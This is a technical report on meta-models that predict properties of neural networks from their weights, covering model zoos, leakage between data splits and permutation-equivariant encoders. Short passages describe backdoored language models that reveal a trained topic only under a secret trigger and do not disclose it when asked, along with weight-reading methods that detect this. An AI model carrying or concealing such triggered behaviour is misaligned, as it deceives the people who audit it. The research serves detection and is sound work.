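# Meta-models that learn from neural network weights

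## Treating trained networks as data

A meta-model is a model that takes the parameters of another neural network, called the subject network, as input and outputs a statement about that network: how accurate it is, what settings its makers used, what data it saw, what hidden behaviour it has, or what program it runs. An image classifier maps pixels to a label such as "cat", while a meta-model maps the numbers inside the classifier to something like "56% accurate" or "trained on photographs of house numbers". This is possible because a trained network is stored as a list of numbers, which another model can take as input.

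### What the numbers are

The simplest kind of neural network is the feed-forward network, also known as a multilayer perceptron. It passes a vector x through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies a simple function σ to every entry, which gives σ(Wx + b). A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W and the matching entry of b belong to one neuron. The row holds the strength of the neuron's connection to each of its inputs, and the bias shifts the result up or down. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in its hidden layer, and two weights and one bias in its output layer.

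Language models are transformers, which use the same ingredients but have more kinds of matrix. A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts four weight matrices in the attention part of each layer: query, key, value and output. Together they control what information each token's vector receives from other tokens' vectors, and how much. Two more matrices form a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that *LoRA* uses as its example, has 175 billion parameters.

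Training sets all these values. It usually starts from random numbers, measures the network's error on some examples, computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the error, moves each one a small step that way, and repeats. No step records what any particular number is for. The result depends on the training data, the random starting point, and the hyperparameters, which are choices people make beforehand, such as the step size. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) lays all of a network's parameters end to end in one long vector and treats the network as a single point in weight space, the set of all values that the parameters can take.

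### The formal setting

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, gave the task a definition that carries over to most later work. Let P be a distribution over images and their correct labels, S a training set drawn from P, and λ the hyperparameters. A training procedure A turns these into weights:

W = A(S, λ).

Once W is given, the network is a fixed function h(·; W), and its expected accuracy is the probability that it labels a fresh example correctly:

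Acc(W) = Pr[h(X; W) = Y], for (X, Y) drawn from P.

So for a fixed P there is exactly one right accuracy for every W. Nobody can write the map from W to Acc(W) down, because nobody knows P, but one can estimate it. Unterthiner and colleagues train K networks with different hyperparameters, measure the accuracy Tₖ of each on held-out test images, and fit a predictor F to the pairs (Wₖ, Tₖ) by making the mean squared error

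(1/K) Σₖ (F(Wₖ) − Tₖ)²

as small as possible. Given a new network, F sees only its weights. Put any other property y in the place of accuracy and this is the general recipe: a meta-model is a map from W to y, learned from pairs (W, y).

The input should be the weights W rather than the hyperparameters λ, because W determines a network's accuracy even when the training data or random seed varies between runs. In that case, the same λ produces different networks with different accuracies. If the data and seed are fixed, λ determines W and therefore the accuracy too.

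Unterthiner and colleagues deliberately restrict the task to weights produced by training runs, a tiny part of weight space. A network made by a different process is out of distribution, so a small error on the original collection doesn't guarantee a small error on that network. The paper also points out that although the predictor receives only weights, it depends indirectly on S, because every network in the collection was trained on S.

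A network's accuracy follows from its weights, but its training settings were chosen before the weights existed. If y is a training setting, predicting it means inverting A, which may have no unique answer. If two optimizers can lead to the same W, even the best meta-model can only estimate the probability of each.

### One function, many lists of numbers

Weights differ from pixels in an awkward way. Take the nine-parameter network from above, with ReLU in the hidden layer, and give it these values:

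- hidden neuron 1: weights (2, −1), bias 0
- hidden neuron 2: weights (−1, 3), bias 1
- output: weights (4, −5), bias 1

For the input (2, 1), hidden neuron 1 gives 2·2 − 1·1 + 0 = 3 and hidden neuron 2 gives −1·2 + 3·1 + 1 = 2. Both are positive, so the ReLU does not change them. The output is 4·3 − 5·2 + 1 = 3.

Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, gives the first neuron weights (−1, 3) and bias 1, the second neuron weights (2, −1) and bias 0, and the output weights (−5, 4). For the same input, the hidden values are now 2 and 3, and the output is −5·2 + 4·3 + 1 = 3, as before. The output stays the same for every input because it adds the same two terms in a different order. Swapping the hidden neurons without swapping the output weights would give 4·2 − 5·3 + 1 = −6, so the network would compute a different function.

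This is called permutation symmetry. In matrix form, the change is W₁ → PᵀW₁ and W₂ → W₂P, where P now stands for a matrix that reorders entries. The two reorderings cancel. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, trace the observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen.

A meta-model that takes the flattened list receives very different inputs for the two versions. The first is (2, −1, −1, 3, 0, 1, 4, −5, 1) and the second is (−1, 3, 2, −1, 1, 0, −5, 4, 1). The distance between them is 14.6, close to the maximum of 15.2 for two vectors of this length, even though the two networks compute the same function.

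Even a small network has a huge number of such copies. The networks that Unterthiner and colleagues trained have only 4,970 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. (A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image, and it corresponds to a neuron.) Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, confirm that the symmetry holds for this design, where the last convolutional layer's output is reduced to one number per filter before the final layer. The filters in each layer can be ordered in 16! ways, about 2.1 × 10¹³. Each layer's filters can be reordered independently, so one function has (16!)³ ≈ 9 × 10³⁹ orderings, and any training collection could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

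This count covers only reordering. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the network's output unchanged. After this change, hidden neuron 1 has incoming weights (4, −2) and outgoing weight 2, and it still contributes 6·2 = 12 to the output.

A meta-model's output is invariant if it stays the same when the subject network's neurons are reordered. Predicted accuracy should be invariant, because reordering the neurons does not change the network's accuracy. An equivariant output is reordered in the same way as the neurons. For example, if a meta-model scores how safely each neuron could be deleted, swapping two neurons should swap their scores. Encoders need specialized components to guarantee these properties by construction.

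### Weight differences and LoRA

Meta-models for language models often take only the change to a network's weights as input. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained base model, which means training it further on narrower data, rather than train a large model from scratch for each use. If the base model has weights W₀ and the fine-tuned model has weights W₀ + ΔW, then ΔW is the weight difference. For example, a parameter that goes from 0.50 to 0.47 during fine-tuning has a difference of −0.03.

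Full fine-tuning can alter every parameter, so ΔW is as large as the model. Hu and colleagues' LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing W₀ and writing the change to each chosen matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the size of GPT-3's attention matrices, a full ΔW has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 together. In their GPT-3 experiment, adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4 cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB.

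Those savings made LoRA files, also known as adapters, small enough to produce by the thousand, as a meta-model's training set requires. LoRA also isolates the effect of fine-tuning for the meta-model, because B, and therefore ΔW, starts at zero. Permuted copies are less of a problem too, because fine-tunes of one base model start from the same neurons in the same order. However, LoRA adds its own ambiguity, since infinitely many pairs of B and A have the same product, as Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) note in *W2T*.

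### Two ways to score a prediction

Most results on numerical properties come as R² or as Kendall's τ. R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of a constant guess at the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Say three networks have accuracies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and a meta-model predicts 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. The errors sum to 0.0025 and those of the constant guess to 0.02, so R² = 0.875. A perfect predictor scores 1 and one no better than the mean scores 0. The best predictor that Unterthiner and colleagues trained on one of their collections reached 0.984, which leaves 1.6% of the constant guess's squared error.

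Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the networks. It is the number of pairs that the meta-model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. If the true order is A, B, C and the predicted order is A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = 1/3. τ ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

τ and R² can disagree badly. Predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three networks above rank them correctly, so τ = 1, but R² = −5. This problem arises when a meta-model is tested on networks trained on other data, where the typical accuracy may be much higher or lower, and Unterthiner and colleagues use τ for those tests. A high τ means that the meta-model can pick the better of two networks, but its predicted accuracies may still be wrong.

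### What people ask of weights, and why not just run the network

The properties that researchers have tried to predict fall into a few groups:

- quality, such as accuracy on a test set;
- training settings, such as the optimizer or the way the starting values were drawn;
- data, meaning what kind of material a network learned from, or whether a particular item was in it;
- hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger;
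- the program, for networks that carry out an algorithm that one could write down in a few lines of code.

Running a network is the obvious way to measure its accuracy, and it usually works very well. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that testing on held-out labelled images is a baseline that is hard to beat. They predicted accuracy from the weights instead because they hoped to learn about training from the weights' structure, and they list reduced computation as a minor benefit. That benefit has since become more significant. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimate language models' accuracy on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from LoRA weights over 50,000 times faster than the standard evaluation. Their method also needs no test questions at prediction time. However, someone must first fine-tune and evaluate a large collection of models (theirs has more than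 ten thousand LoRAs), so the approach is mainly useful to people with many models to screen.

The better argument for reading weights is that they store even behaviours that no test input triggers. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message opened with a code that began with the right three digits. When asked directly what topic they had learned, the models gave answers that scored 1.21 on a five-point scale of closeness to the truth, and asking twenty ordinary questions raised the score only to 1.38. An adapter that Goel and colleagues had trained on 4,660 other fine-tunes with known topics scored 4.76. People checking a model often cannot rely on its fine-tuning data either, because developers do not release it or there is too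 much of it to read.

The experiment is good evidence that the topic could be recovered from the fine-tuned model without the trigger. It is weaker evidence that the topic could be recovered by inspecting the weights alone, because the adapter attaches to the fine-tuned model and makes it answer the question, which still requires running the network.

### Where the idea came from

In 2015, Ateniese et al. trained classifiers on other models to infer facts about undisclosed training data, but they worked with older methods, hidden Markov models and support vector machines. Work on neural networks began in earnest in 2020. Eilertsen et al. trained 16,000 networks and predicted their training settings. Unterthiner et al. trained about 120,000, released them as the Small CNN Zoo, and predicted their accuracy. Both groups used standard models that did not account for neuron order. In 2023, Navon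 et al. and Zhou et al. designed equivariant architectures for weights. Their layers are mathematically equivalent when only hidden neurons can be reordered. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) groups this research with related methods that generate weights, such as *SHINE* (2026), which turns a text into a LoRA in a single pass.

Researchers began using language models to read network weights in 2025 and 2026. An adapter by Goel and colleagues makes a fine-tuned model describe itself. *LoRAcles*, presented at ICML in 2026, instead trains a separate language model to take LoRA weights as input and answer questions about them. According to the documentation of one released version, that version never runs the fine-tuned model.

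Researchers disagree about how much such a reader can learn from the weights alone. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the text of instruction documents from LoRAs that encode them. An encoder that read only the weights picked the correct document from 237 candidates in all 37 test cases. But a map trained to generate the document's text from the weights conveyed only about one bit per thousand tokens, less than is needed to identify the document. Attaching the LoRA to its base model and training a small text generator on top recovered 39–44% of the key instructions. These LoRAs are an easy case, because at least the first stage of the process that produced them trained them to store their documents. Swadha and colleagues allow that better encoders may narrow the gap.

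## Collecting networks to learn from

Researchers call a collection of trained networks with known properties a model zoo. They either train the networks themselves, which lets them decide how the networks differ, or gather networks that other people have published.

### How to build a model zoo

*Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) defines a zoo by a dataset, an architecture and a set of hyperparameters. Only the hyperparameters vary within each zoo. Every network in a zoo therefore has the same number of parameters in the same places, so a meta-model can take each network as a vector of the same length. Varying the architecture too would make a zoo more realistic, but the meta-model would have to accept inputs of different sizes.

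Next, the builder chooses the hyperparameters, either by taking every combination of a few values (a grid) or by drawing each value at random from a range. Each combination is called a configuration. The builder trains a network for each configuration and saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

Each network also needs a label, such as its measured accuracy or one of its recorded training settings. For collections of backdoored networks, or of networks compiled from known programs, the builder picks the label first and makes a network to match. The builder then removes failed runs and divides the rest into a training split for the meta-model to learn from and a test split for checking its predictions.

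### The Small CNN Zoo

Unterthiner and colleagues kept their networks small so that a predictor could take all 4,970 weights at once. They used four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Converting the colour images to greyscale let them use the same architecture for all four.

For each dataset they drew 30,000 configurations at random from these ranges:

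- optimizer: SGD, Adam or RMSProp
- learning rate (the step size): 0.0005 to 0.05
- penalty on large weights: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻²
- dropout (the share of values set to zero at random during training): 0 to 0.7
- starting weights: five ways of drawing them, with a variance of 0.001 to 0.5
- activation function: ReLU or tanh
- share of the training images used: 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%

They trained every network for 86 epochs, or passes through its training images, whether or not it had stopped improving. They reasoned that patterns found by studying only fully trained networks may not hold for networks at earlier stages. They discarded only the 19 networks, out of 120,000, whose training runs had numerical failures such as infinite gradients.

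Many networks that failed to learn remain in the zoo. On the three datasets with equally common classes, the most frequent accuracy is around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. On SVHN, many networks always predict the most common class and score about 19%. A meta-model can therefore get part of its R² on this zoo by separating networks that learned something from those that didn't, which is easier than ranking good networks.

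Even the best network reaches only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unterthiner and colleagues note that the smallest networks they know of with over 90% have around a million parameters. They also saw no overfitting, probably because the networks are so small. The networks did about as well on test images as on training images, even when trained on only 10% of the data. This makes the zoo a poor place to learn how overfitting shows up in weights.

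### Zoos with larger networks and other labels

Schürholt and colleagues trained 50,360 networks in 27 zoos, using eight image datasets. Most have 2,464 to 10,853 parameters, but three zoos contain ResNet-18s, a widely used image classifier with about 11 million. For most networks they saved 51 checkpoints, one before training and one after each of 50 epochs. They also sparsified a copy of each network, removing many of its weights while trying to preserve accuracy, and saved 25 checkpoints of that process.

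This adds up to more than 3.8 million sets of weights, but checkpoints from the same run are far from independent. The same caution applies to other reported sizes. For example, the survey by Han and colleagues lists Eilertsen and colleagues' collection at 320,000, which is 20 checkpoints from each of its 16,000 runs.

The choice of what to vary strongly affects how much the labels differ. In the MNIST zoo where only the random seed changes, final accuracy averages 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. When the hyperparameters also vary, the average is 79.9% and the standard deviation is 30.7 points. The first zoo would therefore be of little use for training a meta-model to predict final accuracy.

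Besides accuracies and training settings, labels can describe the loss landscape, which is how a network's error changes as its weights move away from their trained values. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) records labels of this kind.

All the networks in the Small CNN Zoo and the 2022 zoos started from random weights. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) built a zoo that includes fine-tuned models. They pretrained ten vision transformers (transformers that process images) on ImageNet. Seven learned from labelled images, and three learned without labels by matching altered versions of the same image. They then fine-tuned each one on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, in 24 ways, using every combination of three learning rates, two optimizers, two designs for the final classifying layers and two seeds. The resulting 240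 models have accuracies from about 1% (chance level) to 85%. They kept the inaccurate ones so that users can compare models that differ in a single setting.

Implicit neural representations are a very different kind of subject network, each storing a single image or shape. An image network takes a position as input and outputs the colour there, so running it for every position redraws the image. To build a zoo, researchers train one network per image in a labelled dataset. Each network gets its image's label, so a meta-model can learn to tell from the weights whether a network stores, for example, a shoe or a shirt. These networks take little compute to train, so researchers can produce them in large numbers. The largest collection in Han and colleagues' survey, Implicit-Zoo, has more than 1.4 million SIRENs, which are implicit representations with sine activation functions.

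### Public models as a ready-made zoo

People have already published far more networks than any research group could train. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studies 2 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. These are the networks that people use, so they are closer to what an automated interpreter would have to handle.

Published networks are difficult to learn from because they mostly lack labels. Falk and colleagues point out that documentation is often scarce and that publishers follow different training procedures. Without records, nobody can tell which settings produced a given model, and accuracy can't be compared between models built for different tasks.

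In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), Horwitz and colleagues propose organizing public models into a single graph, the model atlas. Each node is a model with its attributes, such as its task and performance, and each link is a transformation, such as fine-tuning, that turned one model's weights into another's. They suggest using meta-models to fill gaps in the atlas by inferring a model's function, performance and origin from its weights.

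Meta-models that make predictions about undocumented models would have to learn from documented ones. People who document their models may well train them differently too, in which case the undocumented models would be out of distribution.

| Collection | Size | Architecture | What varies | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo (Unterthiner and colleagues) | 119,981 networks | one CNN with 4,970 weights | seven groups of training settings; four datasets | accuracy, loss, settings |
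| Zoos of Schürholt and colleagues | 50,360 networks, over 3.8 million checkpoints | two small CNNs; ResNet-18 | seed only, or seed and settings; eight datasets | accuracy, loss and epoch of each checkpoint; settings |
| Vision transformer zoo (Falk and colleagues) | 10 pretrained and 240 fine-tuned models | ViT-S | pretraining method and seed; fine-tuning settings | accuracy, settings, ancestor |
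| Implicit-Zoo | over 1.4 million networks | SIREN | the stored content | labels of the stored content |
| Hugging Face | about 2 million models | many | whatever publishers chose | often missing |

### Leakage through seeds

A test split is only useful if its networks are really new to the meta-model. Unterthiner and colleagues found that an earlier collection by Jiang and colleagues did not ensure this. It had three networks per configuration, each trained with a different random seed, and the three could end up in different splits. The label was the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Its variance was about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in seed and about 10⁻³ across the whole collection, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.3 and 3 percentage points.

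Suppose a meta-model finds the training network with the same configuration as a test network and predicts the same gap for the test network. Its expected squared error is twice the variance between seeds, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives an R² of about 0.98. It could get this score without learning anything that applies to a new configuration. Unterthiner and colleagues describe this as a possible shortcut but do not show that Jiang and colleagues' predictor used it.

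These networks behave almost identically, but their weights can be far apart. In Schürholt and colleagues' seed-only zoos, the average cosine distance between two final networks ranges from about 0.72 to almost 1, where 0 means the weight vectors point in the same direction and 1 means they are perpendicular. A builder has to use the training records to find such near-copies, because their weight vectors may not be similar.

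Researchers should either train one network per configuration, as Unterthiner and colleagues did, or put all networks with the same configuration in the same split. All checkpoints from one run should also be in the same split, as should all implicit representations of the same image.

Schürholt and colleagues follow the rule for checkpoints by assigning whole runs to training (70%), validation (15%) or test (15%). However, their zoos with varied hyperparameters have ten networks per configuration, and they describe no rule for keeping those ten in the same split. If the assignment is random, over 99.99% of test networks share a configuration with at least one training network. Scores on these zoos would then measure how well a meta-model handles new seeds, and could overstate how well it handles new hyperparameters.

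Reusing the same seeds across configurations causes a separate problem, because networks with the same seed and initialization method start from identical weights. To measure the effect, Schürholt and colleagues built matching zoos, one with seeds 1 to 10 for every configuration and one with random seeds. On MNIST, a linear model reading the raw weights identified which of four initialization methods a network had used 94.3% of the time with repeated seeds, but only 42.6% with random ones. The R² for predicting accuracy was 0.665 with repeated seeds and −0.112 with random ones.

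The linear model had probably learned to recognize particular starting points, which also kept the neurons in a consistent order. When it received summary statistics of each layer instead of raw weights, the choice of seeds made almost no difference (79.8% and 77.6% for the initialization method). Repeated seeds help isolate the effect of one hyperparameter, but a meta-model meant for other people's networks needs to be tested with random seeds.

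### Leakage through shared ancestry

Public models have a similar problem, because many of them are fine-tuned from the same few base models and so have similar weights. In Falk and colleagues' zoo, the average distance between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained ancestor is 325, compared with 2,753 between two pretrained models. Fine-tuning with SGD moved the weights by an average of only 3.2, compared with 448 for AdamW, a variant of Adam. These averages leave out fine-tuned models with less than 65% accuracy. If models are split randomly into training and test sets, a meta-model can recognize a test model's ancestor and predict that the test model resembles its relatives in the training set.

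An ancestor network and all its descendants should stay in the same split, unless the meta-model is intended only for fine-tunes of one base model. In that case, every network it is used on will also share that ancestor, so the networks should be split by fine-tuning data and settings instead.

Following the rule requires knowing which models are related, and publishers often leave that out. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues introduced a method called MoTHer that reconstructs model trees, in which each model is linked to the one it was fine-tuned from. As Falk and colleagues explain, it has two stages:

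1. Compute the distance between every two models' weights and group nearby models into families with a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Within each family, find the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance. To decide which model is the parent, compare their kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so the method adds a penalty to links that run in the wrong direction.

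Falk and colleagues tested MoTHer on their ten pretrained models with 12 descendants each, so there were 120 parent-child links to find. The reported scores correspond to 98 correct links when the descendants were successive checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, 9 to 11 when they also differed in seed, learning rate or final layers, and none with different optimizers. MoTHer's accuracy stayed above 98% throughout, but only because almost no pairs of models are linked, so nearly every "no link" prediction is correct.

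This is a serious failure for anyone who needs the full tree, for example to settle who copied whose model. It matters much less for making a split, which requires only the families, and the families in this zoo are far apart. Real repositories will be harder because some public models are merges of several others and so belong to more than one family, and because distances between weights are not defined for models of different shapes.

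### How many networks, and how varied

Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, varied the number of networks and the mix of datasets those networks were trained on. Their meta-model, SANE, compresses a network's weights into a shorter code and reconstructs weights from it. They trained it on ResNet-18s from the 2022 zoos, used it to generate new ResNet-18s, and measured how accurately these classified images from five datasets without further training.

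The generated networks averaged 23.3% accuracy when the meta-model learned from 100 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 16.4% when it learned from 100 trained on CIFAR-100, and 49.5% when it learned from all 200. Combining the two sets helped even on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 62.5%.

That comparison changes size and variety at once, so Falk, Schürholt and Borth also compared collections of equal size. The single-dataset versions improved a lot with more networks, but the mixed ones still did better. In further runs with 50 to 300 networks from one, two or three zoos, adding networks of the same kind stopped helping earlier than adding networks to a mix. But when they spread too few networks over several datasets, the harder datasets had too few examples and the results got worse.

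They also report that a single-dataset SANE does best on image datasets with a similar number of classes, though this pattern is not very stable. With 100 networks each, the CIFAR-10 version beat the CIFAR-100 version on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 8.5% to 4.8%.

This evidence is indirect for the meta-models in this report, because generating a working network is a different task from predicting a property of an existing one. The experiments also used at most 300 networks. The generation procedure started from five example networks and kept the best 10 of 200 candidates, so the accuracies overstate how well it works. Variety plausibly matters as well as size for prediction too, but the right mix could be quite different.

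### What a zoo costs

Schürholt and colleagues estimate that creating their zoos took around 30,000 CPU hours, or about 36 minutes per network on average. Each zoo took between three hours and three days on machines with up to 64 CPUs. Once a zoo is published, later projects can reuse its networks instead of training new ones, as Falk, Schürholt and Borth did with the ResNet-18s.

Larger networks take much more compute to train. In the vision transformer zoo, each supervised pretraining run took about four days and each unsupervised run about eight, mostly on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. The ten pretraining runs took about 52 days in total. Fine-tuning then turned the ten models into 250, but a split that keeps families together still has only ten families to divide. With seven for training and three for testing, a meta-model's score would depend heavily on which three were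 held out. Each additional family would require another pretraining run, which takes about five days on average.

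## Building encoders that respect neuron order

The encoder is the part of a meta-model that turns a subject network's weights into a vector, or a sequence of vectors, from which the rest of the model makes its prediction. An ordinary network applied to the flattened weights has to learn from examples that copies of a network with reordered neurons are equivalent, whereas an equivariant architecture is guaranteed to treat them as equivalent. Equivariant architectures stack equivariant linear layers, apply a function such as ReLU to each number between layers, and finish with an invariant step if the prediction should not depend on neuron order. A chain of equivariant steps is itself equivariant, so the main difficulty is designing the linear layer.

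### The layer for a single matrix

Suppose the rows and columns of a matrix W may be reordered independently. A linear layer computes each output entry as a weighted sum of all the input entries. For a 16 × 16 matrix, that takes 256² = 65,536 coefficients, and equivariance leaves only four of them free. The coefficient linking an input entry to an output entry can't depend on their positions, because reordering changes the positions. It can depend only on what every reordering preserves, which is whether the two entries are in the same row and whether they are in the same column. These four cases give a layer that one can write as

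H[j, k] = a·W[j, k] + b·(mean of row j) + c·(mean of column k) + d·(mean of W).

Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, derive this layer and credit it to a 2018 paper by Hartford and colleagues.

For a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (5, 11), the row means are 2 and 8, the column means are 3 and 7, and the overall mean is 5. With a = 1, b = 2, c = −1 and d = 1, the top left output is 1·1 + 2·2 − 1·3 + 1·5 = 7, and the whole output has rows (7, 5) and (23, 25).

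Swapping the rows makes the input (5, 11) and (1, 3). The row means swap too, while the column means and the overall mean stay the same. The output has rows (23, 25) and (7, 5), which is the earlier output with its rows swapped. A layer that also doubled the top left output would lose this property, because it would give (14, 5) and (23, 25) before the swap but (46, 25) and (7, 5) after it.

### Why adjacent matrices must exchange information

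In a deep network, each hidden neuron corresponds to a row of one matrix and a column of the next, so reordering the neurons means reordering both matrices in the same way. Applying the four-term layer to each matrix separately ignores this link. In the nine-parameter network introduced earlier, swapping the hidden neurons without swapping their output weights changes the output for the input (2, 1) from 3 to −6. But an encoder that processes each matrix separately and then averages would produce the same vector for the original and the altered network.

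The layer that Zhou and colleagues designed in 2023 adds terms from the neighbouring matrices. The simpler of its two variants treats the neurons of every layer as reorderable, including the inputs and outputs. Let Wᵢ[j, k] be the weight from neuron k in one layer to neuron j in the next, and let a star stand for the average over that index. Leaving out biases, this variant is

Hᵢ[j, k] = a·Wᵢ[j, k] + b·Wᵢ[j, ★] + c·Wᵢ[★, k] + e·Wᵢ₋₁[k, ★] + f·Wᵢ₊₁[★, j] + Σₛ dₛ·Wₛ[★, ★],

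with separate learned coefficients for each i. The first three terms are familiar. The term with e is the average weight coming into neuron k from the previous matrix, and the term with f is the average weight going out of neuron j in the next one. The last sum gives every entry access to the overall mean of every matrix in the network.

In the nine-parameter network, hidden neuron 1 has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weight 4, so both incoming weights receive the term f·4. In the mismatched version, they receive f·(−5). After a ReLU, the averages over the matrix can differ, so the encoder can distinguish the two networks.

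### Blocks, and the ends of the network

Navon and colleagues treat only the hidden neurons as reorderable, which allows a more general layer. Their architecture, DWSNets, builds this layer from blocks, one for each pair of parameter groups, where a group is a weight matrix or a bias vector. The layer adds up the results of the blocks that contribute to the same output group. Each block combines up to three operations: pooling, which sums over a dimension; broadcasting, which copies a value along a dimension; and a dense linear map.

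The bias vectors give the simplest examples. A block from one hidden layer's biases to a different hidden layer's biases adds up the first layer's biases, multiplies the sum by one learned number and copies the result to every neuron in the second layer. It can't treat individual neurons differently, because the two layers can be reordered independently. A block from a hidden layer's biases to themselves has two learned numbers, one that multiplies each neuron's own bias and one that multiplies the sum. The block from the final layer's biases to themselves is a dense matrix, because output neurons have fixed meanings. If the first output is the score for "cat" and the second the score for "dog", swapping them changes what the network does.

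Navon and colleagues prove that these blocks cover every linear equivariant map. They calculate the dimension of the space of such maps for each pair of groups and show that it equals the number of independent parameters in the block.

The dense parts need many coefficients when a network has many inputs or outputs. With L layers, n₀ inputs and n_L outputs, the number grows as (L + n₀ + n_L)². The formula above, the smaller of Zhou and colleagues' variants, needs only on the order of L². It treats input and output neurons as reorderable, which is usually wrong, so Zhou and colleagues add position embeddings, vectors that mark each input and output neuron as distinct. On implicit representations of CIFAR-10 images, the smaller variant classified 46.6% correctly. The full variant, which treats only hidden neurons as reorderable, scored 44.1% with almost three times as many parameters.

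In practice each weight carries several numbers, called channels, and the coefficients above become small matrices that mix them. To predict a single property, the encoder averages each weight matrix and bias vector over every dimension where the order of neurons is arbitrary. An ordinary feed-forward network then turns the averages into a prediction.

### Covering other architectures

The layers above fit plain feed-forward networks and, with small changes, simple convolutional ones. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, have a different symmetry because the rows and columns of their hidden-to-hidden matrix correspond to the same neurons, so any reordering must apply to both. Working out the right layer by hand for each such case is tedious, and Zhou, Finn and Harrison automated the process.

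Their algorithm takes each pair of parameter arrays and lists the indices of the input and the output. It then finds every way to group these indices so that the same reordering affects every index in a group. Each grouping gives one term of the layer. A matrix whose rows and columns are reordered independently has four groupings, which give the terms of the first formula. The recurrent matrix allows all 15 ways of grouping four indices. Some of the extra terms treat the diagonal separately, since a neuron's connection to itself differs from its connections to others. The resulting layer can express any linear function that is equivariant to the specified symmetry, and for feed-forward networks it matches the more efficient variant of the 2023 layer.

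Each of these encoders still fits only one shape of subject network. Representing the subject network as a graph removes that restriction. Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, make each neuron a node and each connection an edge. The node stores the bias and the edge stores the weight. A graph neural network then updates these values in rounds of message passing:

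1. For each edge, a small network computes a message from the edge's value and the values of the two nodes it connects.
2. Each node combines its incoming messages, for example by adding them up, and another small network uses the total to update the node.
3. A third small network updates each edge from its old value and its two nodes.

The total doesn't depend on the order of the messages, so reordering the neurons only reorders the results. The encoder applies the same three small networks at every node and edge, so it can take subject networks of different depths and widths.

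Kofinas and colleagues adapted message passing so that each message multiplies a function of the edge by a function of the nodes, as a running network multiplies a weight by an activation. They also gave each input and output node its own learned label, while the nodes in each hidden layer shared one. Removing the labels lowered accuracy at classifying MNIST implicit representations by 7.5 percentage points, to 83.9%. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points, to 77.9%, in a version that uses a transformer in place of message passing.

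The graph can also represent other components. The activation function becomes a feature of the node. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, becomes a set of edges with weight 1. It also requires the neurons at its two ends to be reordered together, and the extra edges account for this without any new derivation.

Convolutions take more care because they use each weight many times. A 2 × 2 filter that moves across a 4 × 4 image in steps of two has four parameters but makes 16 connections. In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) avoid this repetition with a parameter graph, which has one node per channel and one edge per parameter. This filter therefore gets four parallel edges, each labelled with its position in the filter. They trained a single encoder on five kinds of image classifier, including ResNets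 and vision transformers, with between 970 and 87,658 parameters. Their equivariance proof covers the larger graphs with repeated connections, and they leave a general theory of parameter graphs to future work.

### Scaling, signs and attention heads

Some changes other than reordering neurons also leave a network's function unchanged. With ReLU, one can rescale a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as described earlier. With tanh, one can flip the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The encoders described so far treat a rescaled or sign-flipped network as different from the original.

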